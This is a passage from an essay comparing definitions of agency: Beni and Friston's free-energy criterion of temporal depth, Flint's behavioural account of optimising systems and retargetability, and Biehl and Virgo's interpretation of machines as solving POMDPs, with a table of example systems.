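Beni and Friston accept that minimising free energy is not enough for agency. One can describe a cup of tea cooling towards room temperature as minimising free energy with a simple kind of goal, and evolution also fits the description. They write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot", and they reserve full agency for systems whose generative models have temporal depth, meaning that the models cover the future consequences of alternative actions. Such a system must also include its own actions among the causes of what it senses, as the "strange particles" described earlier do.

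Their example is a person whose tea is too hot. The tea cools without any model of itself. The person can predict that cold milk will help, or can take a careful sip to find out how hot the tea is, after weighing what they would learn against the chance of scalding their tongue.

The table puts these criteria beside the behavioural tests.

| System | Same end from varied starts | New means when blocked | Distinct responses to changed beliefs and values | Planning depth | Models its own actions |
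|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | Yes | No | No | None | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, within the heater's power | No | No | None | No |
| *E. coli* | Usually | Partly, by random turns | Very limited | None; it compares the present with the recent past | No sign of it |
| Planner at the doors | Yes | Yes, if its model includes another route | Yes | As many steps as it searches | Yes |

The two sets of criteria give similar results for these four systems. But the planner differs from the pendulum in having a model of possible futures, and a planner that only maximises reward can have one too. So the criterion identifies planners without showing that they need to minimise free energy.

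Beni and Friston also describe the difference in terms of memory. They call the tea "Markovian", because its present temperature determines how fast it will cool, and agents "non-Markovian", because expectations about the future influence what they do. But whether a system is Markovian depends on which variables one includes in its state. An agent's expectations are part of its present state, and once they are included, the present state of the planner at the doors is enough to give the probability of its next action. Conversely, the tea's temperature alone won't predict its cooling if the walls of the cup also hold heat.

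Observers also cannot easily tell from outside whether a system has temporal depth. The shutter in the earlier example satisfied the equation for expected free energy without comparing anything, and Beni and Friston say that sophisticated systems "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of different choices. Observers therefore need to examine a system's internal workings, or use experiments like the one with the rats, before they can say it plans.

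### Two definitions without free energy

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by its behaviour. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate is an example, because it will still reach the right answer if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. Builders with a blueprint are another, since they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite is not an optimising system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

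This definition excludes some things that last, such as the satellite, but it includes the pendulum. Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system, and says that stronger cases differ in degree. A barrier stops the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance.

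Flint also considers retargetability, which is whether a tiny change could give the system a new target. Changing a few memory registers could make the robot send its ball elsewhere, but no such change would redirect a ball that rolls by itself. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving its leaves a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells. Retargetability is close to the test of changing an agent's values alone, but it doesn't distinguish the planner from the thermostat, because turning a dial gives the thermostat a new target.

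Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent earns rewards by acting on a world whose state it cannot see directly. Biehl and Virgo consider machines that receive inputs, change their internal state and produce outputs. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief about the hidden world. It has to meet two conditions:

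- Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief must be exactly what Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and that input.
- The output must always be an optimal action for the decision problem, given the current belief.

If both hold, Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with the decision problem an agent. This definition gives a precise answer to Stegemann's question about what it would take for a physical state to represent something. It also allows for error, because the machine's beliefs only have to be consistent, not correct. For example, a machine that always opens the door a cue indicates can count as a rational food-seeker even if the cue is actually random. The original physics of the free energy principle, described earlier, does not allow for such an error.

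The conditions are strict in that they exclude the approximate inference that active inference relies on, but they may otherwise be too easy to meet. If a world with a single hidden state and the same reward for every action counts as a decision problem, any machine solves it, including one that never does anything. It would then matter more how rich a problem a machine can solve, and the definition alone doesn't rank problems by richness.

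The definition also favours reward-seeking agents. For instance, the active inference agent that chose the box over guaranteed food would count as optimal only if the interpretation included a reward for information.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of the same research programme, interprets only a system's outward behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between the two cold animals that warm themselves by the same rule. Biehl and Virgo's approach could in principle tell them apart, if the animals' internal states changed in ways that were consistent with one set of beliefs but not the other.
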